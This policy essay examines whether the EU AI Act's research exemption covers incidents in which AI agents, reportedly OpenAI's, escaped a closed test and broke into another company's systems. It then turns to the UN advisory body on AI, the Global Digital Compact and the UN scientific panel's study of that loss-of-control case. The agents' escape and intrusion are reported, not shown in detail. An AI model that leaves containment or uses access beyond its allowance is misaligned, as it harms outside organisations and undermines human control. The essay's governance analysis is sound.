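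On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations might open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.

Both readings have some support in the text. The exclusion covers testing before release, which supports the companies' reading if the models were unreleased. The limit on real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent that accidentally leaves a closed test hardly fits that definition.

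The Commission has a better argument in the duties for models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks that may arise from development as well as from release or use. The companies could reply that the duty falls only on a "provider", someone who has put a model on the market, and so does not cover unreleased models.

There are good policy reasons for the exclusion. Developers find dangerous behaviour by testing for it, and without the exclusion, a company that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong would have a reason to test less. University researchers with no product would need legal advice before running ordinary experiments. The Act was also meant mainly as product law. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, told IESE Insight that the Commission wanted harmonised rules for AI-based products and systems. Researchers must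 still obey other EU law, including data protection law.

The case against starts with harm to people outside the laboratory. An intrusion by an AI agent does an organisation the same damage whether the agent is already on sale or due for release next month. Release used to be a fair sign that software could affect the public, but an agent with internet access can do so before release. Other laws may not fill the gap. The EU's rules on computer break-ins require member states to punish intentional acts, so they fit poorly when an agent does something nobody told it to do.

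The incidents count against the absolute 2023 demand that regulation never concern the underlying research, but they don't show that universities need the full set of duties. A narrower rule could require secure containment and incident reporting for tests of powerful agents that might reach outside systems, and exempt theory, training and harmless experiments. This would suit Myllymäki's preference for regulating uses and effects, because the rule would depend on what a test could do to other people, not on whether its organiser called it research.

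Whether the present Act already covers the incidents depends partly on whether the companies had assessed the risk of escape and whether the models were on the market in some form at the time. If they were on the market, the exclusion for testing before release would not protect the companies. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. The legal question would remain open until the Commission took a decision and, if a company challenged it, the EU courts ruled on what the exclusion covers. The Parliament and the Council could settle the matter for future cases by amending the Act, as they have just done with the Omnibus.

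## The UN advisory body and the case for global AI governance

European law covers AI in the European market, but Myllymäki has also argued for cooperation among all countries. He worked on this for a year as one of the 39 members of the UN advisory body on AI. In a December 2024 interview with FCAI, he explained why he thinks the UN should be involved.

### How the advisory body worked

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the body's members from government nominees and people who answered a public call. There were over 2,000 nominations, and the members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Google's James Manyika and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary, co-chaired the body. Its members included Microsoft and OpenAI executives, academics, officials and campaigners.

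The body published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after it began work. The report set out principles for AI governance, including that it should serve the public interest and be based on the UN Charter and human rights law. The body published its final report in September 2024, after holding 18 expert sessions on specific subjects and receiving more than 250 written submissions.

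All members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI served in a personal capacity, so Myllymäki represented neither Finland nor his university. According to a note at the front of the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the text "represents a majority consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. His name on the list of members is therefore good evidence that he broadly agreed with the report, but not that he supports any particular sentence in it.

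### The seven recommendations

The body found that existing initiatives left many countries out, fitted together badly and often led to little action. It made seven recommendations:

1. **Scientific panel.** Independent experts would publish a yearly report on what AI can do and what risks it brings, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. One model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.
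2. **Policy dialogue.** Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year at the UN to compare their rules. They could also volunteer information about serious AI incidents.
3. **Standards exchange.** Standards organisations, companies and others would keep a common register of definitions and tests. International bodies had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, yet terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" often had no agreed meaning.
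4. **Capacity network.** Linked centres around the world would offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. **Global fund.** Donors would give money, computing time and AI models to countries that could not otherwise get them. A fairly modest fund could pay for training small and medium-sized models, for example to advise farmers in their own language.
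6. **Data framework.** Countries would develop common principles on where training data come from and how developers may use them, along with model contracts for sharing data. The framework would create no new legal rights.
7. **AI office.** A small staff in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these would let the UN inspect a company or stop it from releasing a model.

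### Severe risks and a possible agency

The body's terms of reference invited it to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being. Its members thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

They also concentrated on near-term risks. They mentioned human extinction only as a fear some people had raised in consultations, and wrote that they did not know whether the hopeful or the dark predictions were more likely. A survey of 348 experts from 68 countries, which the body commissioned in May 2024, found similar priorities. Of the respondents, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75% about states using AI in war. Fewer than half were that concerned about AI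 systems acting in ways nobody intended. But the survey covered only the next 18 months, so it is poor evidence of the experts' longer-term fears.

The report describes what an agency might do later, such as set safety norms, investigate incidents, check that countries keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Governments might consider creating one if there were a prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if signs of "superintelligence" appeared. The members also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response could come too late. These thresholds are therefore useful only if governments notice in time that AI has crossed them, and the members proposed using the scientific panel and the dialogue to watch for this.

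### Myllymäki's own argument

In the interview with FCAI, Myllymäki argued mainly that all countries should be included in developing AI that is meant for everyone, which made the UN "the natural choice". According to the article, seven countries belong to all the large AI governance initiatives and 119 belong to none. The advisory body's own figure for countries in none is 118, based on a sample of seven agreements and declarations made outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

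The finding that seven countries were party to all seven documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because one document is a statement by G7 ministers, which only the G7's seven members could have joined. The finding that 118 countries were party to none is stronger evidence. The 118 include 48 of the 54 African countries and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. They were absent from most of the discussions that rich countries organised, but not from every discussion, since the count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024.

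Myllymäki was also concerned about the AI divide, the gap between countries that build and profit from AI and those that mainly supply data and buy services. He said that the Global South had been very vocal about it at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, and was right to want a part in developing AI. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly complained that developing countries risk depending on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own national data. The global fund and the capacity network matter more than the dialogue for getting these countries computing power, which a seat at the UN doesn't provide.

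Myllymäki's third point was about the right to culture, which he said he hadn't known was a fundamental human right. He took it to cover a person's language, religion and "value framework". The legal right is narrower. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to take part in the cultural life of the community and protects religion separately. Neither provision requires a company to make its chatbot fit each society's values.

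Apart from the legal questions, Myllymäki thought it legitimate to fear that Californian companies may not respect "issues that are societal and political, not just technical". A chatbot's developers have to decide what counts as offensive or disputed, and people in countries with no say in those decisions will use the product. But governments can also appeal to culture to justify restricting speech or religious minorities. Myllymäki did not discuss this conflict, but he said that AI should respect human rights and that people need to keep repeating this.

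### Finnish as a test case

Myllymäki's remedy was for small countries to build services in their own languages, or "culturally diverse AIs". The Helsinki company Silo AI and researchers at the University of Turku took this approach in 2025 when they released Poro 2, a set of open models for Finnish and English. They trained the models on LUMI, the supercomputer that CSC hosts, and the models performed better in Finnish than the ones they had started from. Developers can therefore improve AI for a language with about five million speakers without a budget like OpenAI's.

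Poro 2 is a less convincing example of independence, because it is built on Llama 3.1 from Meta, a Californian company, and Silo AI has belonged since 2024 to AMD, a Californian chip maker. An earlier Poro model was trained from scratch, which avoids relying on somebody else's model but takes much more computing for a model of the same size. Improving a model's Finnish is also easier to do and to measure than giving it Finnish values, on which Finns themselves disagree. Finland is unusually well placed, with a powerful public supercomputer and good researchers. Most of the 118 countries lack both such a computer and the money, so they could not simply copy Finland's approach.

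### What went into the Global Digital Compact

The FCAI article says, in its own words rather than Myllymäki's, that the seven recommendations "were included" in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact's AI chapter, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, supports only part of this claim.

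| Recommendation | What member states agreed | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish one within the UN | Yes |
| Policy dialogue | To start one alongside existing UN meetings | Yes, but not necessarily twice a year |
| Standards exchange | To call on standards organisations to collaborate | The aim only |
| Capacity network | To encourage partnerships and use existing UN mechanisms | The aim only |
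| Global fund | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that take the proposal into account | Put off |
| Data framework | To support better data sets and, in another chapter, a working group on data governance | In small part |
| AI office | To ask for a proposal for an office coordinating all the UN's digital work | In a broader form |

Two of the seven recommendations are clearly in the Compact. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says, more accurately, that the recommendations "provided inspiration". The Compact came within days of the final report, so its negotiators probably relied more on the body's earlier briefings than on the finished text.

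The most expensive recommendations fared worst. Alison Gillwald, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* that the final version of the compact had lost much of its commitment to equity and international funding. This matters for Myllymäki's case because the countries he wanted to include got a forum more readily than resources.

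### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted the rules for the panel and the dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members and must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military AI. They therefore cannot take up autonomous weapons, the subject of a treaty that the advisory body had urged states to complete by 2026.

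The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Despite US opposition, the panel includes two experts nominated from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

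The panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its findings cover seven areas, ranging from AI science and security to human rights and culture. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central problem is that policymakers need evidence but may miss the chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. The advisory body had made the same point two years earlier.

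Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. A definition alone doesn't excuse anyone, and Salvaggio acknowledged that the panel's report traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. But governments tend to copy such definitions into their own policies, so the wording still matters.

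The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 from 163 countries. By either count, it included far more countries than the G7 or the summits. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

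The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the need to close the divides in computing and skills, respect for human rights, and the need for international cooperation. The agreement on human rights may be weak. EJIL: Talk! points out that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Finland praised the dialogue as an "inclusive forum", as Myllymäki might have done. According to the same post, access to AI was the subject most likely to produce commitments.

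In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a short study of the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. Its main conclusion is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But the advisory body had said that even the prospect of uncontrollable systems might be a reason to consider an agency, and that prospect is now hard to deny.

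### Objections to a UN role

Critics can point out that the UN duplicates existing work. The OECD, the G7 and the G20 all have AI principles, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is supported by about 30 countries and reviews much of the same research. But the other forums leave out most of the 118 countries, and the UN panel covers subjects such as culture and development that a safety report mostly does not. The objection would be stronger if the UN were also setting rules that conflicted with existing ones.

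The UN is also slow. About 21 months passed between the Compact and the panel's first report. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, or three to five times in those 21 months. But most of the delay came from negotiating the rules and choosing the members. The panel needed only a few months for its preliminary report and published its study of the OpenAI incident within the same season. The panel can probably keep up with AI tolerably well, but the Assembly, which would have to agree on any response, probably can't.

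The lack of binding power is harder to answer. The advisory body pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Its members review each other, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. A similar system might work for AI, but the example counts against Myllymäki's argument, because the G7 founded the task force and other countries accepted its standards later. A small group of powerful countries can agree on strict rules faster than 193 countries can. The usual reply is that countries that join later have to accept rules that others wrote. That matters more for AI than for bank records if Myllymäki is right that AI affects language and values.

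American opposition, which grew during 2026, is the most serious obstacle, since several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. At the start of September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, Guterres asked the General Assembly for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. The same day, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, then told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift into global governance (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

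The American case rests on more than commercial advantage. A global regulator could slow useful technology, and many UN members are not democracies, which is a reason to be wary of giving them power over systems that people use to find information. However, the panel and the dialogue have no such power. The advisory body had kept its proposals modest partly because governments did not want a large new organisation, and the United States still voted against the panel. Weakening the UN's role may therefore not win American support.

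China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China and the United States are also talking directly, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. For the most dangerous systems this may be the quicker route, since an agreement between the two would cover most of the companies able to build them. By itself, it would not help the countries that Myllymäki wanted to include, which would have to accept whatever the two agreed. The UN can give those countries independent evidence and, if donors pay, some computing power and training, but it cannot inspect an American laboratory without the consent of the United States.
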